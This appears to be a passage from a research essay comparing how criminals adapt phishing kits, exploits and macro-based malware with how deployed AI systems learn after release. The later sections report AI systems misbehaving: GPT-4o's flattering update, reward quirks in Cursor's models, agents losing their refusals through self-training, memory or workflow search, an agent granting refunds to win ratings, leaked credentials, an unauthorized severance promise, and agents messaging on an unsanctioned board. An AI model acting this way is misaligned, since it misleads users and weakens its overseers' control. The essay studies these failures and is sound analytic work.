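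Platforms also commonly offer A/B testing to their customers, so a fraudster can buy the most rigorous form of measurement as an ordinary customer. As with a criminal dashboard, its availability does not prove that fraudsters use it. How strongly these systems steer fraud towards susceptible people also depends on how soon a platform recognises the fraud and how much one click changes what a user sees next. Platforms have the records needed to find out, but outsiders see only a small part of them.

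After the platform bans the fraudster and the advertisement disappears, a user who clicked on the fake offer may still be recorded as interested in investments, and the next fraudster's advertisement can then reach the same person. The second fraudster can therefore benefit from the first one's experience without having heard of them, whereas in a market for phishing kits, a criminal benefits from another's experience by obtaining a copy of the kit.

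## How quickly do phishing kits and malware change?

Criminals copy one another's phishing kits, and researchers compare the kits' files to work out which descend from which and how much changed with each copy. Studies of kit code have mostly found near-copies and short chains of revised versions, not the long chains one would expect if criminals steadily improved their tools in response to results. But studies of web addresses and email attachments have found change within hours or months.

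### How researchers reconstruct descent

Researchers first need copies of the kits. Some phishers leave the kit's archive file on the server that hosts the fake site, where an automated program can download it. Phishers were doing this in 2008, when Cova and colleagues collected kits. For *Catching Phishers By Their Bait* (2021), Bijmans, Booij and colleagues also searched 50 public chat channels used by fraudsters, following links from one channel to the next until they found no new ones.

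One common way to compare the code of two kits is to divide the number of files they share by the number of distinct files in the two together. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (Nahapetyan, Khare and colleagues, 2025) puts kits in the same family if they score 90% or more. If two kits have 20 files each and share 19, they contain 21 distinct files between them and score 19 ÷ 21, or just over 90%. If they shared only 18, they would score 18 ÷ 22, or 82%, and would not qualify.

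Researchers then connect each kit to the ones most like it, and some use the date of the first report to decide which came first. In *Phishing Kits Source Code Similarity Distribution*, a University of Ottawa team tested its method on 235 versions of WordPress, a program for building websites whose history is public. The method put the main releases in the right order and got 73% of the links between versions right, but it had trouble ordering small patches because they differ so little. Phishing kits have no public history, so researchers can't check their family trees in the same way.

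Attempts to work out which version came from which can go wrong in several ways. The date of the first report shows when somebody noticed a version, not when its author wrote it, so an original found late can look like a copy. Two fake pages may be similar only because both authors copied the same bank's website. Collections miss kits when careful criminals delete the archive, and a live page does not reveal the code on the criminal's server. If researchers compare whole files, changing one character makes a file count as different.

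Phishing kits seldom include the message that brings victims to the page, and this is the most important omission for studying whether criminals learn. A crew could rewrite its messages every day without changing anything that these researchers compare.

### A few versions, used for a long time

The most direct measurement of how fast phishing changes uses 54,575 phishing pages from January 2016 to October 2017. Researchers counted each page's elements by type, such as images and input boxes, and linked pages with similar counts in date order. They then studied the 62 most varied groups of linked pages, which covered about half of the attacks.

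In these groups, criminals modified a page about once every 186 days on average, and a version stayed in use for around 267 days. The average chain had fewer than two modifications between the earliest known version and the latest. Criminals kept reusing the same master versions, which made up about 10% of all versions but accounted for about 35% of the attacks.

The chains are short partly because the study was short. The data covered 670 days, and at one change every 186 days, even an unbroken chain could have had only three or four changes. The pace of change is better evidence than the length of the chains, and it is slow for a trade whose websites often disappear within a day.

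Improvements also seem not to have spread widely. For almost 80% of the pairs of groups, the most common combinations of changes overlapped by less than a tenth. This suggests that a change made in one line of kits usually stayed there, which is evidence against the view that good ideas spread through the whole criminal population. But the researchers compared page elements, so they would have missed cases where two developers built the same feature in different ways.

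The Ottawa comparison is much larger, with 20,871 kits and over 182 million lines of code. As many as 90% of the kits shared at least 90% of their code with another kit. In 40% of cases the difference was less than about 1,000 programming words, which is small for kits that averaged more than 8,000 lines. The kits' reconstructed family tree looked very different from that of WordPress, a single product that developers revise over many years.

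Near-copies show that copying is common, but they are little help in measuring how quickly kits change. A hundred copies distributed in one afternoon would leave much the same pattern as a hundred copies used unchanged for ten years. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026), which examines kits from 2020 to 2023, describes itself as the first study to track how kit code changes over time. Most earlier work grouped kits without tracing their development.

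Bijmans and colleagues collected 70 Dutch kits and sorted them into 10 families. Between September 2020 and January 2021 they found 1,363 domains that used these kits. The median domain was online for 24 hours, but the domains used only a small number of different kits. They also noticed that when somebody sells a kit for a fixed price, others often give it away later to frustrate the seller. A kit can therefore spread because people want to spite its seller, whether or not it makes more money than its rivals.

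*Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (Venturi, Colajanni and colleagues, 2022) examines 2,245 kits and describes a small community of expert developers who supply a much larger number of phishers. The developers earn more by selling more kits, so they reuse large parts of their earlier work. They also add new functions, which buyers receive without having to invent them.

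More recent collections contain similar signs of reuse. *What's in Phishers* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes 18,865 kits that an automated program downloaded between July 2021 and January 2024. Of these, 29.3% were duplicates, and one kit appeared in 204 campaigns. Automated checks found at least one potential security flaw in 88.8% of the 13,344 distinct kits, and 12.5% contained a back door or another weakness that an outsider could easily exploit.

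Kit authors may learn from experience despite these flaws. A kit with sloppy security may collect passwords just as well as a secure one, and if defenders rarely exploit the flaws, they do the criminal no harm. A feedback loop driven by takings would not correct such flaws, even if it steadily improved the features that affect how many victims type in a password.

Nahapetyan and colleagues grouped live pages by what their code does in the visitor's browser, so they didn't need to find the kit itself. They sorted 434,050 pages into 11,377 groups, an average of 38 pages each, and found a seven-year-old open-source kit still in use. The method scored 97% on pages whose kits were known. The score fell to 69% when adjusted for one mass-deployed kit that dominated the test, so the number of groups is only a rough guide to the number of kits.

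### The attacker who avoids work

Research on malware explains this slowness better, because economists and security researchers have modelled the decision to change. Much malware gets into a computer through an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or flaw, in the computer's software. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) assume that a new exploit has a large fixed cost, while an existing one costs almost nothing to keep using. An attacker then has good reason to keep the old exploit while it remains profitable. People who give security advice often assume instead that criminals will use every vulnerability they can.

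Suppose an exploit works on 1,000 outdated computers, each worth $2 to the attacker. A second exploit for the same program would cost $1,000 to develop. At first it would add nothing, because the attacker can already infect every computer it would reach. Now suppose that each year, owners fix the first flaw on half of the computers that still have it but leave the second flaw open. After one year, the attacker could use the second exploit to regain 500 computers, worth $1,000, which would just cover its cost. If it cost $1,500, the attacker would need to regain 750 computers, which would take two years.

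The published model includes the timing of income as well. In simplified notation, the best time to wait before the next update is

delay = (1 ÷ *δ*) × ln[*C* ÷ *r* − *E* × *δ* ÷ (*λ* + *δ*)]

where *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* the income from each computer, *E* the number of additional computers it would reach, *λ* the rate at which owners repair their machines, and *δ* the attacker's discount rate, meaning how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The term *C* ÷ *r* is the number of computers needed to pay for the exploit. Expensive exploits lengthen the delay, and a large pool of new victims shortens it. If a new exploit costs almost nothing, there is no reason to wait, and the model gives the all-powerful attacker of conventional security advice.

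Hughes and colleagues argued that criminals cannot afford to experiment. In this model, even a rich criminal would put off experimenting because the old method still makes money.

To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used records from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. They could not see when criminals developed an exploit, so they measured the time between successive attacks on similar computers. The later attack was more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only when the two were at least about 800 days apart. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, put the life of an exploit at two years, but it used the same Symantec data source, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

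The model also predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit per version of a program. The data mostly agreed, but attackers did exploit two vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7, which had become public 98 days apart. The published exploit for one was essentially the code for the other, rearranged and with different variable names. The second exploit had taken almost no work to produce, so this case fits the model's reasoning about effort even though it breaks the rule.

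Other causes could produce the same delays. Perhaps only a few people can write reliable exploits, or criminals struggle to find suppliers for the parts of an attack. Allodi and colleagues consider the first unlikely, given how many sellers compete in underground markets, but cannot exclude either. Their statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in how many computers were attacked. Security software records only the attacks it recognises, which probably makes old exploits look more dominant than they are. The model also describes mass attacks, not attacks by specialised groups that study a single valuable target.

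### What happened when Microsoft blocked macros

The clearest case of criminals adapting quickly is their response to a change in Microsoft Office. They had long used macros, which are small programs inside Office documents, to install malware when people opened an attachment and allowed the macro to run. In October 2021 and February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would block two kinds of macro by default.

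Most of the figures on what followed come from Proofpoint, a company that sells email security. In 2021 it counted almost 700 campaigns that used one kind of macro and nearly as many that used the other, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that macro campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns with the main replacement file types rose by nearly 175%. By early 2023, CyberScoop reports, macros had "barely made an appearance" in the company's campaign data. IBM's security researchers found that spam carrying one kind of macro fell by 93% in a year.

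The speed is striking because criminals had relied on macros for almost three decades, according to Channel Post MEA's summary of another Proofpoint report. The work-averse model can explain both the long wait and the sudden move. Owners usually repair their computers one at a time, so an exploit's income shrinks slowly, but a change in default settings removes a large share of victims at once. If the 1,000 computers in the invented example fell to 100 within a month, the $1,000 exploit would recover 900 machines worth $1,800, so there would be no reason to wait another year.

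Macro campaigns had already fallen by two-thirds before the block was fully implemented, which CyberScoop dates to July 2022. Blind selection cannot respond to an announcement, because the old method has to fail first. Some criminals had presumably read the news and prepared, which is closer to how Kenney's drug traffickers adapt than to how bacteria do. But the decline also depended on the activity of a few large groups. Use of one kind of macro jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active, and Emotet's activity dropped in April, so comparing two months can exaggerate or hide a wider trend.

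Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* reports that after one or a few groups adopted a replacement technique, several others would be using it within weeks or months. Only some of the more sophisticated criminals had the time and resources to develop and test their own methods. This pattern resembles Ekblom's account of a few pioneers and many imitators. Imitation was much faster here than in the phishing pages of 2016 and 2017. Proofpoint believes the criminals were testing which methods worked best, though it could see only the messages they sent.

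Criminals kept changing their methods, trying and dropping several kinds of attachment. ITPro's *Malicious URLs overtake email attachments as the biggest malware threat* reports a later Proofpoint finding that email attacks used links four times as often as attachments. Only 8.3 million of about 3.7 billion link-based threats in six months were meant to deliver malware, so the finding does not mean that the macro users all moved to links.

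### Pages that disappear before they can improve

Phishing sites change even faster than attachments, mainly because new ones replace the old. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) tracked 286,237 phishing addresses over five months, checking each one every half hour until it went offline. Half were offline within 5.46 hours of discovery, but a minority lasted much longer and raised the average to 54 hours. These times start when somebody reports the site, so they are not evidence that phishing sites are now shorter-lived than the Dutch domains or the attacks that Oest and colleagues timed from first victim to last.

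In the final comparison, only 10.5% of the sites had changed between discovery and takedown. Most operators apparently replaced a site after takedown instead of changing it. Sites lasted an average of 54 hours, so a criminal who wanted to keep one page online all year would need about 162 addresses, but could use the same kit for all of them. A defender who counted addresses would record 162 new attacks even if the criminal never changed the code.

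Lee and colleagues also report that sites whose appearance changed more often survived longer. The median life was 1.93 hours for sites with a single visual change and about 17 days for those with more than 100. They interpret this as evidence that visual changes help a site survive, but the causation could easily run the other way. The sites were checked every half hour, so a site online for two hours could show only about four changes, and a site needed at least 50 hours to show 100. Long-lived sites would therefore have more recorded changes even if the changes did nothing to help them survive. A fairer test would be to take sites that had all survived for the same time and see whether those that had changed more by then went on to last longer.

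### Fast surface, slow core

The measurements conflict much less once they are arranged by what changed.

| Part of the crime | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Address of a phishing page | Median of 5.46 hours after discovery |
| Version of a phishing page | About nine months in use |
| Exploit used in mass attacks | About 800 days before a new one became more likely |
| Macros as a way to deliver malware | Almost 30 years, then a collapse in little more than a year |

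The parts that change fastest are cheap to replace and easy for defenders to block. A new web address costs little, so criminals use one for a few hours and move on. Storm's operators likewise changed their web addresses far more often than the text of their spam. A kit takes more work to replace, and blocking an address does not damage it. The business of deceiving people and then selling or using what they give away stayed the same through every change in the table.

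Much of the visible change in crime is therefore a response to methods being blocked. Criminals kept using macros for decades, though they could have looked for something better, and gave them up when Microsoft intervened. This is still a feedback loop, but like the refunds for fake antivirus software, it protects an existing income and may leave criminals no better off.

Some changes look like attempts at improvement. Criminals modified the phishing pages of 2016 and 2017 mainly to aim at a new target or to add features, such as a request for card details after the victim logged in. Some of the Dutch kits imitated several banks at once and began with a harmless-looking page to gain the victim's trust. Criminals did not need these features to get around blocking, but the features could plausibly raise the income from each visitor. None of the studies measured whether they did, so it is unclear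 whether criminals kept them because of results or because they seemed like good ideas.

The speed of change is a poor measure of learning. An operator may replace 162 addresses in a year without learning anything from them, while another may have used the same kit for three years because it was the best of several they tried. To identify learning, researchers would need to know how much each version earned and whether that affected which one the criminals used next. Kit archives don't contain this information.

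Most of the evidence that core code changes slowly also comes from kits that researchers could download or pages they could observe. In a phishing-as-a-service operation such as Tycoon 2FA, the developer keeps the main code and can update it for every customer at once. Old copies don't remain on hundreds of servers, and outsiders may never see the earlier versions. Code in these services could change considerably faster than code in the archived kits, particularly if AI-written variants reduce the effort of producing a new version. That effort is the main reason the work-averse attacker waits.

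## How can an AI agent learn after release, and who controls it?

Criminals are slow to change the core of a method because writing new code takes work and the old code still makes money. AI developers have less reason to wait. A company that runs a hosted model can update it for every user at once, and an agent that keeps notes can behave differently on its next task without an update. Deployed learning can happen in at least five ways.

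| Route | What counts as a result | Speed | Who can see the change | Who can undo or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer retrains on usage data | Ratings, usage, A/B tests | Months | Developer, and users who notice | Developer, for everyone at once |
| Frequent updates to the weights | Accepted suggestions, users' replies | Hours, or overnight | Developer; on a private device, perhaps nobody | Whoever kept the old weights |
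| Agent memory | Ratings, finished tasks | The next task | Anyone who reads the notes | Operator or user, if they can find the right note |
| Tools an agent makes or collects | Whether the tool worked | The next task that needs it | Anyone who reads the code | Operator, until others copy the tool |
| Operators copy successful set-ups | Test scores, income, reputation | As fast as people copy | Nobody sees every copy | Each operator, for one copy |

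### A release every few months

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. Before a release, the company runs automated tests, asks experts to try the model and then A/B tests it on a small number of users. The April 2025 update that made the model flatter users went through all of these checks.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward for thumbs-up ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the model's main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

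Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever the main signal counts for less than two-thirds of the total. A developer who gradually adds other rewards may therefore see nothing wrong until training suddenly begins to favour the flattering answer.

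OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving. That night, before withdrawing the update, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This quickly removed much of the problem without retraining. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so many of them could have encountered the problem over the weekend.

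OpenAI decided to release the model based on tests that didn't measure sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. It promised to add tests that do, and said bad behaviour could block a release even when the A/B results look good.

### A release every few hours

Cursor has shortened the same loop to hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe the training of Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The result that matters is whether the user accepts the suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

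0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Training therefore pushes the model to show nothing when users are less likely than that to accept.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, users who had accepted 25 out of 100 suggestions would now accept about 25 out of 79, and their main gain would be having 21 fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

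This kind of training needs data from the version it is changing. Once the weights change, the clicks already collected are reactions to the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new one to learn how people react to it. In 2025, each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The five-hour cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, includes automated tests before each release. Composer increasingly asked questions instead of making risky edits, because a quirk in the reward meant it was never worthwhile to start editing again. Cursor's engineers saw the share of edits falling and changed the reward. They also stopped Composer's broken tool requests by counting them as failures.

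Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. Each attempt then serves as a bug report. The argument is plausible for a coding tool, since a programmer can see that an edit is missing. It is less reassuring about GPT-4o, because many people who tried the flattering version liked it.

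The pace of releases also limits human checks. OpenAI took about two days after release to recognise the mistake. At one release every five hours, a company could put out nine more versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the faulty one before it. At Davos in early 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if models keep learning after deployment, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Cursor reruns its tests on every version, which helps with faults that someone has thought to measure.

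### Why new lessons erase old ones

The weights of a leading model normally stay fixed after release, and a user who praises an answer does not change them. A chatbot that seems to remember a customer is usually reading notes stored separately from the weights.

One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities when it trains on something new. Researchers described it in small networks in 1989, and it still affects large language models.

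A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows the cause. Suppose the first task requires *a* + *b* to equal 10, and training has settled on 5 and 5. A second task requires only that *a* equal 8. Training on the second task alone raises *a* to 8 and leaves *b* at 5, so the answer to the first task becomes 13. Setting *a* to 8 and *b* to 2 would satisfy both tasks, but errors on the second task give no information about *b*, so training on that task alone cannot find this solution.

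One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, which researchers call replay or rehearsal. In the toy model, errors on the first task would then push *b* down to 2. Another is to make smaller changes. If training stops when *a* reaches 6.5, the answer to the first task is wrong by only 1.5, but the second task is half learned. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes forgetting as proportional to how far an update moves the model. A third remedy, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. A model trained this way forgets less than one that is fully retrained, but learns less.

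*CLaaS* (2026), which presents a service for updating models from feedback on their work, cites evidence that forgetting is worse in larger language models.

Fixed weights also protect a model from its users. If every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could quickly teach a model to be racist. Transformer notes that enough updates from well-meaning users would probably also make it forget its original training.

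### Continual learning in late 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way during 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, was more doubtful. He thought Nested Learning, a much-praised Google design with fast- and slow-changing layers, probably just made a model forget a little less.

The research published since then shows partial progress. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, which learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then to answer questions about biology. The researchers measured forgetting as

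backward transfer = average of (final accuracy − accuracy just after learning)

over every task except the last. A negative value means that later lessons damaged earlier ones.

GEPA caused the most severe forgetting, even though it doesn't change the model's weights. It rewrites the model's instructions, scores the variants and keeps the best. It improved performance on the finance questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. The instructions had become specialised for finance, much as weights can. The most stable method changed the weights but also trained the model to stay close to its previous version. It finished all three tasks at or above its starting level but was slow to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning, which trains on a score for each answer, replaced outdated facts best but was sensitive to errors in the score.

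Errors in the score are hard to avoid when the score comes from users. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a small model learns overnight from a day's work, as it might on someone's phone. The model attempted 30 tasks a day, mostly shopping for simulated customers. A judge decided which attempts had succeeded, and the model trained on those. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", some a year long.

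When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp then trained a separate model to read the customer's reaction, but one version counted polite thanks as success. When customers thanked the assistant for trying and said they would look elsewhere, the assistant learned to repeat the failure. Three of five lives collapsed after the first night. A better version, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, kept four of five lives close to the level of a perfect judge for two weeks. Those four then declined too, apparently because they had too few lessons, although the lessons were still accurate.

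Across 97 two-week lives, agents with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to end with worse results (rank correlation −0.81). In a customer-service test, 80% of the lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The reader had understood the customers correctly, but the customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. A fraudster who receives a payment has a more reliable signal, because the payment is the result the fraudster wanted.

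Kongsilp's models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and the eight-method comparison used one with 8 billion. Leading commercial models are much larger, so these results are weak evidence about what the major laboratories can do with unpublished methods. In released products, memory remains the easier choice. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls routine weight updates a problem of trust as well as tooling, because a company needs ways to detect forgetting, trace a change and reverse it. The author guesses that busy, valuable services with clear feedback will adopt such updates first, and Cursor fits that description.

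### Forgetting how to refuse

A model can lose its safety training in the same way it can lose any other ability. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where an agent improves itself and becomes harmful in ways nobody intended. They looked for it in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or the way they organised their work.

To study the effect of changing a model's weights, the researchers compared models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves, mostly in coding and planning. Every model became less safe. Safety declined gradually when the researchers repeated one method for 200 steps and tested the model every ten. An agent trained to operate a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

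The practice tasks contained nothing openly harmful, so a filter for harmful training data would not have prevented the decline. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. But some of the models were "base" models, which had not yet been trained to act as safe assistants. Their results are weaker evidence about finished products, because developers normally add safety training before release.

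### When an agent rereads its notes

Memory can cause a similar loss of refusals without changing the agent's weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a set of software repairs three times and save the strategies it used. In a separate test, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before this work and 54.4% when given the saved strategies. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

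Another of their experiments followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. This is a full feedback loop, in which one result changed many later attempts. Such a sudden change is harder to catch than the gradual decline in the self-trained models, because a single customer can cause it between two inspections.

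To test more models, the researchers wrote the memories themselves, for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had earned praise told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven leading models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. The researchers chose memories that rewarded a bad habit, so this figure shows how readily models follow a bad precedent. Real memories may contain far fewer bad precedents. Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, lowered the rate to 51.4%.

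Ordinary notes in an agent's memory can cause harm even if they never led to a reward. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that had seen two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a different employee £25,000. The assistant summarised these offers in its memory as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

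Al-Tawaha and colleagues first ran an email agent on messages from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore froze the memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each frozen copy on the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if an agent without memory had answered the same request safely.

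Violations usually became more common as the memory grew. In two simulated offices, systems that searched widely through old notes reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent exchanges often stayed between 10% and 20%. Some test requests had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary office should expect. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose as the memory grew.

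The pattern also held for OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms whose agents work directly on a user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless notes about routine programming. Agents built on four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI then exposed passwords and other credentials more often, and none flagged the problem. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5.

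These agents drifted, but they did not learn from results. Nobody had rewarded the severance promise, and the notes stayed in memory whether or not they had been useful. So while a better reward might have prevented the refund habit, the severance mistake calls for a smaller memory or a check on what the agent retrieves. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a check that examines the retrieved notes before the agent answers. It caught at least 97% of the violations, but its overall scores imply that around half of its alarms were false.

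Anyone with access can read a note, which makes memory the easiest part of an agent to inspect. Removing a bad lesson is harder than deleting one note, because the agent may already have summarised that note or used it to write others. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that malicious content can persist, spread and resist clean-up, and finds that operators lack good ways to trace where a memory came from or confirm that a deletion worked. Routine maintenance can also cause problems, and *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) mentions an agent that worked reliably for weeks and then silently got worse after its memory was condensed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that agents keep as little as possible, in a form that people can review and revoke.

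An operator who controls the official memory may still miss other ways agents can pass on information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that shared information on an unsanctioned message board during an evaluation.

### Tools an agent makes for itself

Some agents write a small program to solve one task and save it for later. Whether the tool is kept usually depends on whether it worked. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool that found personal details such as names and phone numbers in customer records. The harm came when the agent used the same tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

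The researchers built 25 pairs of tasks to test this. The first task in each pair invited the agent to make a tool, and the second was more sensitive. Agents built on eight leading models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. Sometimes the tool itself had a security flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. As with phishing kits, a program's success gives nobody a reason to fix flaws that don't stop it from working.

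Agents that collected tools from others did worse. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When the instructions explicitly asked for a safety check, that model refused 69% of the time. Much of the problem was therefore the lack of such an instruction, though even with it the model let through almost a third of the dangerous tools.

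Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each tool when the agent makes it and judging it again before each new use, though they did not test this. The second check matters more for the medical example, since a scan of the code alone would have found nothing wrong. Qi and colleagues list a specific safeguard for each stage of an agent's work from perceiving to reflecting. For learning, they list only the logging that applies to every stage, although in the text they also call for safe rules on updates and expiry dates for sensitive data.

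### Copying the set-ups that succeed

People who run agents can also learn from one another. When one operator finds a combination of instructions, tools and steps that works well, others copy it. This can happen without changing the model or giving any agent a memory, because the lesson is kept in the mix of set-ups in use, as it was in the mix of newsletters.

Shao and colleagues studied an automated version of this process. A program called AFlow started with an agent that answered coding questions in a single step, tried variations for 20 rounds and kept the set-up that scored best. The winning set-up produced three answers and chose among them. The agent refused 36.3% of harmful coding requests before the search and 5.6% afterwards. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

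Nothing in the winning set-up looks dangerous. Its final step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which is sensible for an ordinary coding question. Given a harmful request, however, it could choose a fully working malicious program over a harmless imitation. The search measured only whether the code was correct, so it did not penalize this. Adding an instruction to consider safety at the final step reduced the success rate of harmful requests only to 77.5%.

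Operators who copy a successful agent may also copy a weakness that doesn't show up in its test scores, much as people who used phishing kits also got hidden code that sent the stolen data to someone else. The first operator to find the weakness can fix their own copy and warn the others, but can't make them act. The company that runs the underlying model can sometimes help by changing it for everyone, but not if the operators run an open-weight model themselves.

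## How far has AI joined the criminal feedback loop?

Criminals, like other operators, adopt AI set-ups and copy them from one another. For a comparison with deployed learning, which results, if any, the AI responds to matters more than its share of the work, which news reports usually stress. The AI may write a lure without using any earlier result, revise a lure or program after an attempt fails, or improve over many attempts based on which ones earned money.

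| What the AI does | What it reacts to | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the material | Instructions and facts about the target | Strong |
| Revises after a failure | An error message, or a victim who hesitates | Good for software, thin for lures |
| Improves from what earned money | Payments over many attempts | No well-documented case |

### AI as a writer

In a controlled experiment, AI wrote spear phishing emails, which are tailored to a particular person, about as well as human experts did. For *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An automated tool searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile and wrote a message to suit it. The profiles were accurate in 88% of cases.

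In the control group, 12% of recipients clicked a link in an ordinary phishing email. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails written by AI alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people, so the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one person. The gap between tailored and ordinary emails is much too large to be luck, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points between the AI and the experts.

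The participants had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which helped the tool find the right person. Their clicks led to a harmless survey, so the experiment did not measure how many would have given up a password or money. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, wrote most of the emails. Today's models are far more capable, so the result is best read as a minimum for what AI can do in such a test.

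Criminals now seem to use AI for this kind of writing on a large scale. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports a rise in device-code phishing, in which the victim enters a short code on a genuine Microsoft login page and unknowingly signs in the criminal, without revealing a password. The security company Huntress counted 1,380% more of these attacks in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, or almost 15 times as many. If Huntress compared totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold, because the later period was two months shorter.

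The increase can't be credited to AI writing alone. A rise this steep usually starts from a low base, and Microsoft describes earlier device-code attacks as typically narrow in scope. Microsoft also attributes the 2026 campaign's higher success rate to automation and to a technical change that removed a common cause of failure in older attacks.

Huntress found no two identical lures across hundreds of incidents, which suggests that criminals used AI to personalise them. But Storm's operators were already varying their wording in 2007, apparently to confuse spam filters. AI may be doing the same job better. According to the University of Strathclyde's summary of research on criminal forums, hiding the patterns that defenders look for is among the most successful criminal uses of AI.

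Unique messages can make learning harder, because a message sent to one person produces a single success or failure rather than a success rate. To learn from thousands of unique messages, a criminal would have to group them by some shared feature, such as the story used, and record the outcome of each. Huntress's finding is evidence that the messages vary a great deal, but not that anyone selects among the variants.

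### When replies become cheap

AI can change which frauds are profitable even if it learns nothing. In the earlier example based on Herley's argument, each reply cost $20 in labor to handle, and the absurd story made more money than the believable one because it drew far fewer replies.

If a chatbot handles the correspondence for $1 per reply, the order reverses. The believable story brought in $10,000 from 1,000 replies, so it now makes 10,000 − 1,000 = $9,000. The absurd one brought in $6,000 from 50 replies and makes 6,000 − 50 = $5,950. With *c* as the cost of a reply, the two are equally profitable when

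10,000 − 1,000*c* = 6,000 − 50*c*, so *c* ≈ $4.21.

Below that cost, criminals no longer gain by putting off doubtful readers. A fraudster who had learned from years of results that the absurd story paid best would now be following an outdated lesson. Researchers could track how common the most implausible scam messages remain as AI takes over the correspondence. If fraudsters respond to their takings, these messages should become rarer; if they mostly copy, the messages should persist for years after they have stopped being the best choice.

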